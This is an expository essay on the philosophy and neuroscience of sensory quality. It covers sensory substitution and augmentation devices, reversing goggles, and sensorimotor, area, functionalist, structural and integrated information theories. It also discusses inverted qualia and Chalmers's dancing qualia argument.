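Moving the camera helped people recognise shapes. Users who had to name a circle, square or triangle with a fixed camera were still close to chance after 60 trials. When the experimenters corrected their mistakes, users got 60% right after 54 trials. With correction and a camera they could move, they got 100% right after the same number. The team at first concluded that people could recognise little or nothing with a fixed camera, but withdrew this when experienced users quickly and accurately judged the direction of stripes without moving it. Judging depth was harder, and these users all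 scanned a tilted checkerboard repeatedly to tell which edge was nearer.

Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, offers a different explanation of why control matters. The brain has to infer the most likely cause of a pattern on the skin, and the usual cause is something touching the skin. A passive user has no evidence against that. A user who turns the camera and feels the pattern change has evidence of another cause, because turning a camera doesn't normally change what is pressing on your back. This user also knows which way the camera points, and needs to know this to locate an object, because a pattern in the middle of the back means "straight ahead" only if the camera points straight ahead.

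On Briscoe's account, control is useful because it provides information, which a passive user could in principle get in another way. Suppose a motor turned the camera while the user's hand rested on it, so that the user always felt where the camera was pointing but never controlled it. Briscoe would expect the user to begin to perceive objects at a distance, while Hurley and Noë would expect the user to go on feeling touch.

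### Is it sight, touch or something like reading?

One trained user, a philosophy student named Guarniero, wrote that "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". For him, objects came to have a top, a bottom and two sides, but no depth. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) points out that philosophers have relied heavily on this one report, and that a philosophy student is not a typical volunteer.

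People who once could see sometimes report experiences that are more clearly visual. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011, *Recruitment of occipital cortex during sensory substitution training linked to subjective experience*) trained 18 blind people for three months to identify shapes by touch, and seven spontaneously reported seeing flashes of light. Deroy and Auvray note that such flashes are documented in people who lost their sight later in life, but not in people born blind. This suggests that the flashes depend on a visual cortex that has previously processed input from the eyes. If touch signals produce flashes by reaching that cortex, this is a case of dominance. The flashes would then be visual because of where the signals went, not because the person had learned to use touch as sighted people use their eyes.

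Other devices turn pictures into sound. The best known, the vOICe, scans a picture from left to right, using higher pitch for higher positions and greater loudness for brighter areas. Two late-blind users have described visual images while using it, though these may have been memories of how familiar objects looked. In an experiment by Auvray and colleagues, blindfolded sighted people more often compared the experience to seeing when they were locating an object, and to hearing when they were identifying one. Some said it was like having sonar. So people using the same device and the same ears can describe the experience differently depending on the task, although being asked to compare the senses may have influenced their answers.

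Ned Block holds that the camera device gives people sensations of touch, which they use to perceive space. Jesse Prinz also thinks the experience remains one of touch. A user might report an object two metres away because they have learned what a buzz on the back means, just as someone can learn that a knock means a visitor at the door.

Hurley and Noë reply that perceiving with the device resembles seeing in ways that ordinary touch doesn't. The user perceives only the side of an object that faces the camera, and nearer objects hide farther ones. When the user turns left, things seem to move to the right, and when the user approaches something, it seems to grow. Hurley and Noë concede that a trained user who paid attention might still feel the vibrations. The resemblance is real, but it concerns what users can find out about objects. Block can accept all of this and still say that users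 find these things out by touch.

In *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, Kiverstein and Farina take the middle position that trained users feel touch, but not merely touch. This seems to describe users' reports best. It means the device has added something to touch without replacing its quality.

Deroy and Auvray think that using these devices is more like reading than like touch or sight. A reader learns a code that links marks on a page to words already known by ear. With practice the decoding becomes automatic, and the marks stop looking like mere shapes, yet nobody concludes that the reader hears with the eyes. Similarly, a vOICe user who recognises a right angle already knows what one is and has learned which sound stands for it. The comparison explains why users benefit from explicit teaching, and why they learn new objects faster when the objects belong to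 a category they have practised. It also explains why, after fifty years of development, the devices remain slow and give access to few objects at a time.

One objection to the comparison with reading is that some people start using a device without being taught its code. Deroy and Auvray reply that some children also work out how to read before any lessons. They accept that the comparison fits sound devices better than the camera chair, where a round object makes a round pattern. The ducking is harder to explain as a kind of reading, since readers don't duck at the word "ball", so at least some of what the chair's users learned seems more like perceiving than decoding.

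An experience can lack its usual pleasantness and still be visual. People born blind who gain sight after cataract surgery report at first that colours and faces leave them unmoved. The shapes people perceive with the devices also don't bring the pleasure or displeasure that the same shapes bring when seen, but this alone doesn't show that the devices fail to provide sight.

### Wearing a sense of north

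A device can also supply information that no human sense provides, so there is no familiar quality that the new experience could resemble. In *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005), Nagel, Carl and colleagues tried to create a new quality of experience this way, using a belt with a compass and a ring of vibrators. The vibrator facing north is always on, so when the wearer turns right, the buzz moves left around the waist.

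In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues studied nine people who wore such a belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks, and five who did the same outdoor training without one. Eight of the nine wearers and none of the controls reported a new sense of space. One wearer wrote that "Space is getting wider and deeper" and described being aware of landmarks out of view. The wearers didn't report feeling the Earth's magnetic field. According to *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (2014), the vibration gradually became a kind of spatial information.

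The questionnaires don't clearly show that the buzz stopped feeling like a buzz. Wearers rated how much they agreed that they perceived the belt's signal as vibration and, in a separate item, as "something different". These statements seem opposed, but agreement with them tended to rise and fall together. König and colleagues combined them into a single measure, which increased more than any other over the seven weeks. The increase could therefore mean that wearers noticed both the vibration and the information it carried.

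Expectation is another concern. The team chose motivated people who were good at introspection and asked them to pay attention to how they perceived space. The controls had no belt, so they had no reason to expect a new sense. Controls wearing a belt that buzzed in a direction unrelated to north would have been a better comparison. The brain scans are also inconclusive. Before training, a touch area next to S1 responded more when the belt was on than off, and this difference disappeared afterwards. But that comparison combined the belt wearers with the controls, so wearing the belt may not have caused the change.

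The belt also didn't significantly improve people's ability to find their way back to a starting point. A later experiment, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023), did find that six weeks with a belt helped people learn the layout of a new environment. Recent work still concentrates on performance. For example, Warren, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Guiding locomotion with a vibrotactile belt* whether vibrations can guide people with impaired vision as they walk. But a person can walk accurately with a belt whether the signal feels like a direction or like a buzz that means "turn left".

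In *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue*, Negen, Slater and Nardini (2025) tested whether people only use a new signal or also feel it more directly. They taught people that the pitch of a tone indicated how heavy a box was. After 32 practice lifts, people gripped and lifted harder from the start of each lift when the tone signalled a heavier box, as they did when a box looked bigger.

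If two boxes weigh the same, the larger one feels lighter, even though people expect it to be heavier. The tone had the opposite effect. When it misleadingly signalled a heavier box, people said the box was heavier. They seem to have used the tone as information about the weight, without it changing how heavy the box felt in the way size does. Learning to act on a signal therefore doesn't guarantee that it will feel like a natural one, though the training lasted only about an hour and longer practice might produce a different result.

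Some people have small magnets implanted in their fingertips, which tug at the skin near electrical equipment. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, these people say a magnetic field feels like an invisible bubble whose shape they can explore by hand. They can now detect something new, but they still describe it as something they touch.

### Goggles that swap left and right

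Goggles that reverse left and right make the wearer's right hand look as if it is on the left, though it still feels as if it is on the right. When the wearer turns their head, the whole world seems to swing round. The psychologist James Taylor reported in 1962 that after long and intensive practice, a wearer's vision corrected itself. At first a ghostly second image of an object appeared on its true side, and eventually the wearer saw the object only there. The change depended on what the wearer had practised. After the wearer had cycled a lot, buildings appeared on the correct side, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until the wearer had practised reading.

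Charles Harris offered another explanation, in which vision stays the same and the sense of where one's limbs are changes. The right hand comes to feel as if it is on the left, where it appears to be. Vision then seems normal because the wearer has gotten used to it, as people can get used to mirror writing.

| | Right hand looks to be on the | Right hand feels to be on the |
|---|---|---|
| Without goggles | Right | Right |
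| On first wearing them | Left | Right |
| After practice, according to Taylor | Right | Right |
| After practice, according to Harris | Left | Left |

Either change would end the conflict between sight and the felt position of the hand, so we can't tell from good coordination which one happened. Hurley and Noë argue that Harris's version would leave the wearer making mistakes. For example, a woman might move her wedding ring to her right hand because that hand now looked and felt like the left one. To avoid such mistakes, she would have to take what looked and felt left to be right. Her experience would then, they say, be no different from that of Taylor's wearer. This conclusion follows if felt qualities depend on practical know-how, as they believe, but Harris had no reason to accept that. Hurley and Noë admit their prediction would be hard to check.

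Later evidence favours the view that people's actions adapt while the appearance of things stays the same. In 1999, David Linden and colleagues reported on four people who wore goggles that turned the image upside down for six to ten days. They quickly learned to move and reach accurately, but none said that the world looked upright again. Their perception of bumps and hollows, which depends on where the light seems to come from, still matched the inverted image. This was a better test than asking whether things looked normal, because getting used to an inverted world wouldn't affect it. The result shows that skilled action can return while the appearance stays wrong, but it doesn't refute Taylor's report, because his training lasted longer and reversed left and right instead.

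Researchers have also used prisms that shift the image sideways to test whether people must move themselves to adapt. In experiments by Richard Held and Alan Hein, people who watched one of their hands through such prisms adapted if they moved the hand, but not if an experimenter moved it in the same way. Briscoe cites later experiments in which people adapted when someone else moved the hand, and even when they kept still, provided the mismatch between where they saw the hand and where they felt it was obvious. As with the camera, movement seems to help mainly by providing information.

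Even if Taylor was right, the change was in which side things appeared to be on. Nobody claimed that the goggles changed the colour of anything or turned sight into another sense.

### Hurley and Noë's argument

Hurley and Noë argue that the area of cortex can't determine a felt quality, since a blind Braille reader's visual cortex seems to take part in touch. The source of the input can't fully determine it either, since an amputee may feel a stroked face in the missing hand. The camera device gives a second reason, because the experience changes with practice even though the vibrations go from the skin to S1 both before and after.

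They also consider a rule that cortical areas keep their old sensation when the new input comes from the same sense, and take on a new one when it comes from a different sense. Synaesthesia seems to break this rule, if it is a case of dominance. Even if the rule were true, it would only describe what happens, not explain why.

Their own hypothesis is that felt quality depends on how input changes as a person moves, and on the person's practical grasp of those changes. Blinking interrupts sight but not hearing. Walking towards a bell makes it sound louder and fill more of the visual field. An area of cortex should take on a new quality when rerouting changes the pattern linking movement and input, and the person can explore the new pattern. If the input is "dangling", meaning that nothing the person does affects it, the area should keep its old quality.

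Hurley and Noë think their account explains the connection between brain and experience better than a list of brain areas could. People who are told that activity in some area goes with seeing still ask why. Hurley and Noë believe people stop asking once they are told that seeing is what changes with blinks, head turns and obstacles. That is plausible for the difference between sight and hearing, but harder to believe for red and green, which a person explores with almost identical movements. Hurley and Noë answer that the felt difference between red and green is also much smaller than the one between seeing and hearing.

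The argument depends heavily on the camera device. If its users feel only touch, which they use to perceive space, S1 has kept its felt quality and the second reason fails. Andy Clark raises a different difficulty, which Kiverstein and Farina accept. A person's interactions with the world may help explain what an experience is of without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

In the reported cases of amputees, an experimenter strokes the patient's face, so the signal reaching the hand area is "dangling", meaning that it isn't tied to the patient's own movements. Based on their hypothesis, Hurley and Noë predict that if patients stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, they would come to feel the touch in the face instead of the missing hand. In support, they cite a patient of Ramachandran's whose phantom hand had been stuck in a painful position for ten years. When he tried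 to move both hands while a mirror made his good hand appear where he felt the phantom to be, he felt the phantom move and the pain eased.

The mirror experiment shows that seeing a movement can affect a phantom, but it made the patient's phantom hand livelier, whereas the hypothesis predicts that the feeling should leave the hand. Shaving or washing in front of a mirror is also a rough test, because people stroke their own face while watching. A referred feeling that survived years of this would count against the hypothesis. There may also be less to explain than Hurley and Noë assumed, since people who have never had a phantom also report referred sensations when an experimenter leads them to expect some.

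The hypothesis predicts that the visual cortex of blind Braille readers will take on the quality of touch, because they actively move their fingers over the dots. Hurley and Noë asked what would happen if someone stimulated that cortex when the person wasn't reading. Later experiments did this with magnetic pulses, and some readers felt tingling in their fingers. Deroy and Auvray report that in the matching experiment with a camera display on the tongue, three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people felt tingling on the tongue after training.

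These results fit the prediction for Braille but are a problem for the account of the camera device. If practice with a camera makes touch become like sight, one might expect a pulse to the visual cortex to produce something like sight in a trained user, but it produced a sensation of touch. Hurley and Noë could reply that a brief pulse doesn't vary with the person's movements as a camera image does. But neither do the pulses given to Braille readers, so this reply would also weaken the support those results give the hypothesis.

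### Does the cortex generate experience at all?

Hurley and Noë allow that every difference in experience may come with a difference in the brain. They argue only that looking at the brain alone won't explain the difference in experience. O'Regan goes further and holds that sensations aren't the sort of thing a brain could generate. On his view, the softness of a sponge consists in the way it gives when you press it. If someone claimed that a certain rhythm of nerve-cell firing generated the feeling of softness, one could always ask why that rhythm felt soft and not hard. He thinks the question no longer arises if softness is a way of interacting with the sponge, which the brain makes possible.

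O'Regan also argues that changes in the cortex are too slow to cause these changes in experience, though they can improve them. A person who has just learned to drive can feel the tyres touch the kerb, and a writer feels the paper at the pen's tip at once. The rubber hand illusion begins within minutes when an experimenter strokes the hidden hand and the rubber one together, and users of the camera device report something like vision within hours or even minutes. Cortical change does happen when monkeys learn to use a rake, but it may take weeks.

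The argument works against explanations that require new nerve fibres to grow, but it doesn't exclude cortical explanations in general. Existing connections can become effective almost at once, as they do when a nerve is cut, and activity in the cortex changes from moment to moment without lasting changes in its wiring. A person who looks from a red cup to a green one has a new experience immediately, and nobody takes the speed of that change as evidence that the cortex isn't responsible.

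The rubber hand illusion is also awkward for a theory based on a person's own movements. The person sits still while someone else does the stroking, yet the felt location moves. O'Regan would say that the brain is finding the best explanation for a match between what the person sees and feels. This explanation is close to Briscoe's account of the camera and doesn't require any skill in moving.

Time and practice don't always change a sensation in the way O'Regan's examples suggest. The people with artificial arms saw the thumb touch things every day for up to 28 months, but they kept feeling the touch in the same place. In the rubber hand illusion, touch can seem to move to the rubber hand within minutes, perhaps because the seen and felt strokes match closely and the real hand is out of sight.

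The pen, the car and the rubber hand all change where a touch seems to be, but it still feels like touch. Of O'Regan's examples of fast change, only the camera device might turn one kind of sensation into another, and even he says its users get "something like" a visual sensation.

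## Which theories of sensory quality fit the evidence?

No theory of sensory quality fits all the evidence without extra assumptions. The simplest theory, that a sensation's quality depends on which area of the cortex is active, makes the clearest predictions. But it has difficulty explaining why some blind people feel tingling in their fingers when a magnetic pulse stimulates their visual cortex. Three other theories explain the quality by what a brain state does, by how it compares with other states, or by how the cells in the active network affect one another. They can accommodate this finding more easily, but partly because they predict less. Unlike the sensorimotor hypothesis, these four theories give no special role to the person's own movements.

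### How can the brain tell sight from touch?

Impulses in the optic nerve are much like impulses in a nerve from the hand. In *Identification and integration of sensory modalities* (2009), the neuroscientist C. M. A. Pennartz asks how the brain identifies one stream of signals as sight and another as touch.

The place where a signal arrives in the brain seems to affect its felt quality because of what the cells there are connected to. *TEVSER*, a 2026 paper on the evolution of self-representation, holds that a signal's identity depends on its location in the network and not on its form. But location can't be the whole explanation. Hurley and Noë imagine a microscopic alien that lands in the visual system and looks around. It could not tell from the local activity whether the person was seeing, hearing or experiencing anything at all. And if a surgeon could move a patch of visual cortex to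 another part of the skull while preserving all its connections, the person would presumably go on seeing as before.

Pennartz proposes that the brain identifies the senses by comparing them, using a network of brain areas, some serving one sense and others serving several. Closing the eyes, for instance, interrupts signals from the eyes but not from the fingers. *Brain uses two codes for one sensory experience* (University of Amsterdam, 2009) describes how timing could help. A cell's firing rate would signal a feature such as colour or texture. Its phase (whether it fires in step with another cell or alternates with it) would signal how the two cells' features are related.

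This could explain why the rewired ferrets treated lights as lights. The signals reaching their auditory cortex still changed when they moved their eyes, so comparing these signals with others could have identified them as visual. But sorting signals into two groups doesn't explain why one group feels like sight and the other like touch, rather than the reverse.

### Four answers

James gave the classic version of the area theory when he wrote that the place excited in the cortex does most to determine what an adult feels. Brain damage is some of the best evidence for it. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, note that damage to certain parts of the cortex can permanently end a person's experience of colour, even in memories and dreams. Koch, Massimini and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, conclude that the activity most closely tied to particular experiences is mainly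 in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, which includes sensory areas. They don't conclude that location alone determines the quality of an experience, and one of them, Giulio Tononi, developed a different theory.

Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury usually causes and that makes people distressed and protective of the injured part.

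Dennett's *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* applies functionalism to consciousness, arguing that for a state to be conscious is for it to be widely available to the rest of the brain, and that consciousness is not an effect of that availability. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the weaker view that a system's functional organisation determines its experiences by a law of nature but is not identical to them.

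Structural theories identify a quality by how it resembles and differs from other qualities. Red, for example, is similar to orange and very different from green. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes how people's similarity judgements arrange colours in a ring, although wavelengths of light form a line. We can therefore learn something about experience from this arrangement that we couldn't learn from the light.

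Suppose someone rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between orange and yellow as 2, and between red and yellow as 4. Swapping red and yellow leaves all three ratings unchanged, so they don't determine which end is red. If the person also rates purple as differing from red by 3 and from yellow by 7, the swap would reverse those two ratings and so could be detected. With enough colours, any rearrangement may change at least one rating.

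Researchers in the Qualia Structure programme use this idea to compare people. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity judgements for more than 90 colours. A computer matched the patterns from people with typical colour vision without assuming that one person's red corresponded to another's. But a match is necessary, not sufficient, for two people to have the same experiences. *Structure & Quality* (2025) treats the connection between structure and quality as an open question, and measures separately how much each reveals about the other.

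Structural theories also face a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. If a theory specifies only a pattern of relations, too many things fit that pattern. "One item halfway between two others" describes orange, red and yellow, but also three musical notes or three temperatures.

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that the quality of an experience corresponds to the pattern of causes and effects within the network that produces it. Balduzzi and Tononi give the example of a binary counter in the state 11. Its mechanism distinguishes 11 from 00, 01 and 10, each in a different way. A device that only detects 11 can be in the same state, but its mechanism does not distinguish among the other three.

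According to Balduzzi and Tononi, a silent cell contributes to an experience only if it could have fired, so two networks with identical activity can have different experiences. This leads to the odd prediction that disabling cells that were already silent should change the experience.

Hendren and colleagues summarise IIT's claim as "all quality is structure". They admit, however, that nobody can break redness down by introspection and that IIT's structure for colour is still a placeholder. *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, a 2025 paper, borrows from IIT the idea that a network's qualitative side comes from its patterns of connection, but does not adopt IIT's mathematics.

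### A touch felt in the old place

When surgeons moved finger skin and its nerve to a thumb, many patients felt a touch on the thumb as a touch on the finger. The area theory predicts this, because the nerve still leads to the finger's part of the cortex. The theory has difficulty explaining patients who later report the correct location. Researchers recorded brain activity in only one cornea patient, and he may be an example, since signals from his eye still reached the cortex that serves the forehead.

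Functionalists have to decide how much of the world to include in a mental state's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains Ned Block's distinction between "long-arm" roles, which include objects in the world, and "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin. After the operation, touches to the thumb caused the sensation, and patients used it to control the thumb. On a long-arm view, it should have come to feel like a touch on the thumb, but an unexpected prick still made patients think of the finger. A short-arm view fits this better, because the signal's effects inside the brain had changed less.

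Under a structural theory, the sensation could have stayed in the finger because it still resembled other finger sensations. But predicting this would require a link between felt similarity and brain activity, and Weber and colleagues' brain scans of people with repaired hands provide only weak evidence of one.

IIT also predicts the old location, as long as the connections within the conscious network haven't changed. It treats the felt extent of space as a quality in its own right and attributes it to cells connected in a grid. Its supporters have so far worked this out mainly for vision, and they would need a similar account of the felt layout of the body.

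### A touch that comes to hurt

After a capsaicin injection, pulses to a touch fibre produced soreness as well as touch. An area theorist can say that the signals now also reached whatever part of the brain produces pain. But Penfield found no area for pain, so the theorist has to name the cells involved before this explanation predicts anything.

Functionalism fits the result easily, since the pulses now had some of the effects of an injury. It is harder to say which effects are essential to pain. If distress is essential, the morphine patients who no longer mind their pain aren't really in pain. If it isn't, functionalists need another way to distinguish pain from a strong touch.

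If a structural theory is right, the brain's response to the pulses should have become more like its response to a burn. The volunteers still felt touch too, so the response should have kept some resemblance to the brain's response to ordinary touch. Researchers could test this by scanning people during the same experiment, as long as they chose their measure of similarity beforehand.

Under IIT, the quality can change without any new connections in the cortex, because an experience depends on the network's current state as well as its wiring. A change in the spinal cord could put the cortex into a different state within minutes. But IIT has no worked-out structure for pain, so it is compatible with the soreness but doesn't yet explain why the pulses felt sore instead of, say, cold.

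### A tingle from the visual cortex

The tingling that some early-blind Braille readers feel when their visual cortex is stimulated is the hardest of these results for the area theory to explain, because the theory implies that the sensation should be visual. The theory can still be right if the pulse also excited S1 and S1 produced the tingling. It could also be right if early experience determines which quality each area produces, but then the area is no longer the basic explanation.

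A functionalist would expect tingling if the visual cortex had taken over part of the work of touch, but it is unclear what counts as the same work. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a 2026 review, reports that an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. The area's job has stayed the same if that job is detecting motion, but has changed if it is detecting motion by sight. Functionalism predicts a change in felt quality from sight to touch only under the second, narrower description.

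A structural theory predicts that activity in these readers' visual cortex resembles the activity that touch produces elsewhere in the brain. If the resemblance were the same in readers who felt tingling and readers who felt nothing, that would be evidence against the theory.

IIT gets some support from the ferrets, because rerouting the signals changed the connections within their auditory cortex as well as its activity. The blind reader is harder for IIT to explain, because their visual cortex may keep much of its grid of connections. IIT attributes visual space to that grid, so one might expect a pulse there to produce a sensation spread out in front of the person, not one in a fingertip. IIT's supporters would have to identify a difference in connections that makes the experience one of touch.

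The table lists results that would count against each theory.

| Theory | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Active area | The blind reader's tingling continues while the brain's touch areas are silent |
| Functional role | Two people have the same functional organisation but different qualities |
| Pattern of similarities | Two qualities differ although each has the same place in the whole pattern |
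| IIT | Disabling silent cells in the conscious network leaves the experience exactly the same |

An experimenter could try to produce only the results for the area theory and IIT, and even the test of IIT requires knowing which cells belong to the conscious network. Two planned experiments test IIT's account of space more directly. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) concerns the small region of each eye's view where the retina has no light-sensitive cells. Less visual cortex serves this region, so IIT may imply that it feels smaller than it is. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people with damage to the early visual cortex. IIT predicts that part of their felt space is missing entirely and that distances across the gap seem distorted.

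### Could two people have opposite colours?

Functionalism would be refuted by two people who had the same functional organisation but different experiences. The difference would be hard to observe, because both people would give the same reports, so philosophers have argued about whether such a pair is possible. In 1689, John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both people would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", and neither would discover the difference. The argument doesn't need a real case, though exchanged cone pigments might produce something similar.

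The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's version starts with a change that someone would notice. In outline, it has four steps:

1. A person wakes up to find that red things look green and green things look red.
2. The person learns to call tomatoes "red" again, but remembers that they used to look different.
3. The person forgets how tomatoes used to look, and now behaves exactly as before the change.
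4. If that is possible, someone could have had inverted colours from birth without anybody knowing.

One objection is that human colour experience is asymmetrical. The strongest yellows are lighter than the strongest blues, so a person with Locke's inversion would call the strongest "blues" lighter than the strongest "yellows", and others would notice. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Shoemaker and Block reply that functionalism is supposed to apply to every possible creature, so a creature with a symmetrical range of colours would refute it. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that any range of qualities could be symmetrical.

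Structural theories face the same challenge as functionalism, because a perfect inversion would preserve every similarity. The area theory and IIT can allow inverted colours, as long as the two people's brains differ in the way each theory requires.

Another objection concerns the third step. Someone who has adapted completely and remembers no difference may be seeing red as red again. Block designed his Inverted Earth example to avoid this problem. A traveller goes to a planet where everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The traveller wears lenses that reverse the colours again, and so notices nothing unusual. The locals call their yellow sky "blue", and after many years the traveller's word "blue" also means yellow. Block concludes that the long-arm role has changed while the experience of the sky has stayed the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia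 of Philosophy points out, real lenses and human colour vision wouldn't allow such an exact reversal, so this argument also depends on an imagined creature.

### Dennett's surgery

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) argues that even the first of Shoemaker's steps is less clear than it looks. Suppose you wake up after secret brain surgery and the grass looks red. The surgeon might have crossed the signals from your eyes, or left them alone and altered the connections through which you compare today's colours with remembered ones. You would be equally astonished either way, and you couldn't tell by introspection whether your experience of colour or your memory of it had changed.

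Daniel Dennett imagines an operation on a coffee taster called Chase that makes sugar taste salty and salt taste sour. Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar "sweet", returns to his old food preferences and passes every test as he did before. The old taste of sugar may have returned, or sugar may still taste the way salt used to and Chase's memory may have changed to match.

A complete account of Chase's brain might not settle whether the old taste has returned. Suppose it showed that he had adapted through a change in how he compares tastes with memories. The old taste could have returned if this comparison happens before the conscious taste arises, but only his judgement has changed if it happens afterwards. Dennett argues that neither Chase nor a physiologist could determine which comes first. He concludes that there are no qualia, if they are supposed to be private properties that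 we know directly and that are independent of all our reactions.

The same difficulty arises when a cornea patient says a touch has moved from the scalp to the eye. But real adaptation is often incomplete, which makes it more informative than Chase's. Two of Boe's thumb patients, for example, had adapted to ordinary touches but still felt sudden pains in the donor finger. Dennett accepts that tests can provide indirect evidence when one factor has changed much more than the other.

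Operating on only half of Chase's tongue would also help, because he could compare sugar on both sides at once instead of relying on memories from years ago. If the two sides still tasted different after he had learned to call both "sweet", his use of the word would have changed before the taste did. If they tasted the same, there would be stronger evidence that the quality had been restored, though the way he compares the two sides might also have changed.

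### Dancing qualia

Chalmers uses another imaginary operation to defend a form of functionalism. He supposes that a silicon copy of your brain could have the same functional organisation, down to single nerve cells, but see blue where you see red. If your brain were replaced with silicon a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to produce a noticeable difference in colour, because red and blue are so different.

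Chalmers imagines adding the relevant silicon circuit to the first of the two systems on either side of that step, as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the nerve cells and the silicon. If the two systems see different colours, flipping the switch back and forth should make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the person wouldn't say that something strange was happening, or even pause. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone paying attention could fail to notice such changes in their colour experience. He concludes that the silicon copy would see red too.

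The argument depends on whether a person must be able to notice such a change. Noticing it requires comparing the present colour with the one a moment ago, and that comparison is part of the functional organisation, which by assumption stays the same. A critic can therefore say that we should expect the person not to notice. Chalmers would answer that this separates experience from judgement too drastically. Molecules in the brain change all the time without affecting its organisation, so if such details could alter our colour experiences, those experiences might be changing now without our noticing. The answer has some force here, because nearly all the human evidence about felt quality assumes that people can notice when an experience changes. That makes the alternative inconvenient, but it could still be true.

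*Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) argues that the argument has a gap nobody can close. *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"* accepts that the conclusion could be true but denies that the thought experiments support it. Chalmers concedes that the thought experiments leave room for very slight inversions, and for qualities that depend on a system's history or speed. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, adds that the principle doesn't show that silicon could be conscious, since the laws of nature might allow only living cells to have the required organisation.

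Even if the argument succeeds, we can't use it to determine which change matters in the real cases. Moving a nerve, injecting capsaicin and going blind early in life all alter the nervous system's organisation, so Chalmers's principle is consistent with the experience changing or staying the same.

### Doesn't experience depend on the brain anyway?

Hurley and Noë argue that experience can depend on the brain without dominance being the rule. Dominance would follow if any activity in the hand area were enough for a feeling in the hand, because the source of the activity wouldn't matter. But they point out that activity in the same area can differ in many ways. In an early-blind reader's visual cortex, the cells may fire in a different rhythm, or affect different parts of the brain, than in a sighted person's.

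Dependence on the brain means only that experience can't differ unless something in the brain differs. This is compatible with dominance, and also with deference if the area's activity or connections change along with the quality. A counterexample would require two brains that were identical in every relevant respect but whose owners had different experiences. None of the surgical or sensory cases comes close to that.

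### Why is there any experience at all?

Like Hurley and Noë, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) separates what makes a state conscious from what makes it an experience of one thing rather than another. Evidence from changed nerve routes bears almost entirely on the second question. The capsaicin volunteers, for example, were conscious before and after the injection.

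Comparing a conscious person with an unconscious one might identify the brain activity that consciousness requires, but one could still ask why that activity comes with any experience. Chalmers calls this the hard problem. He thinks an account of the brain's structure and functions will always leave the question open. Dennett thinks that once we have explained everything the brain does with its information, including why people say they have experiences, there is nothing left to explain. Moving a nerve or rewiring the cortex can't settle this disagreement, because both philosophers would expect the patient to give the same report.
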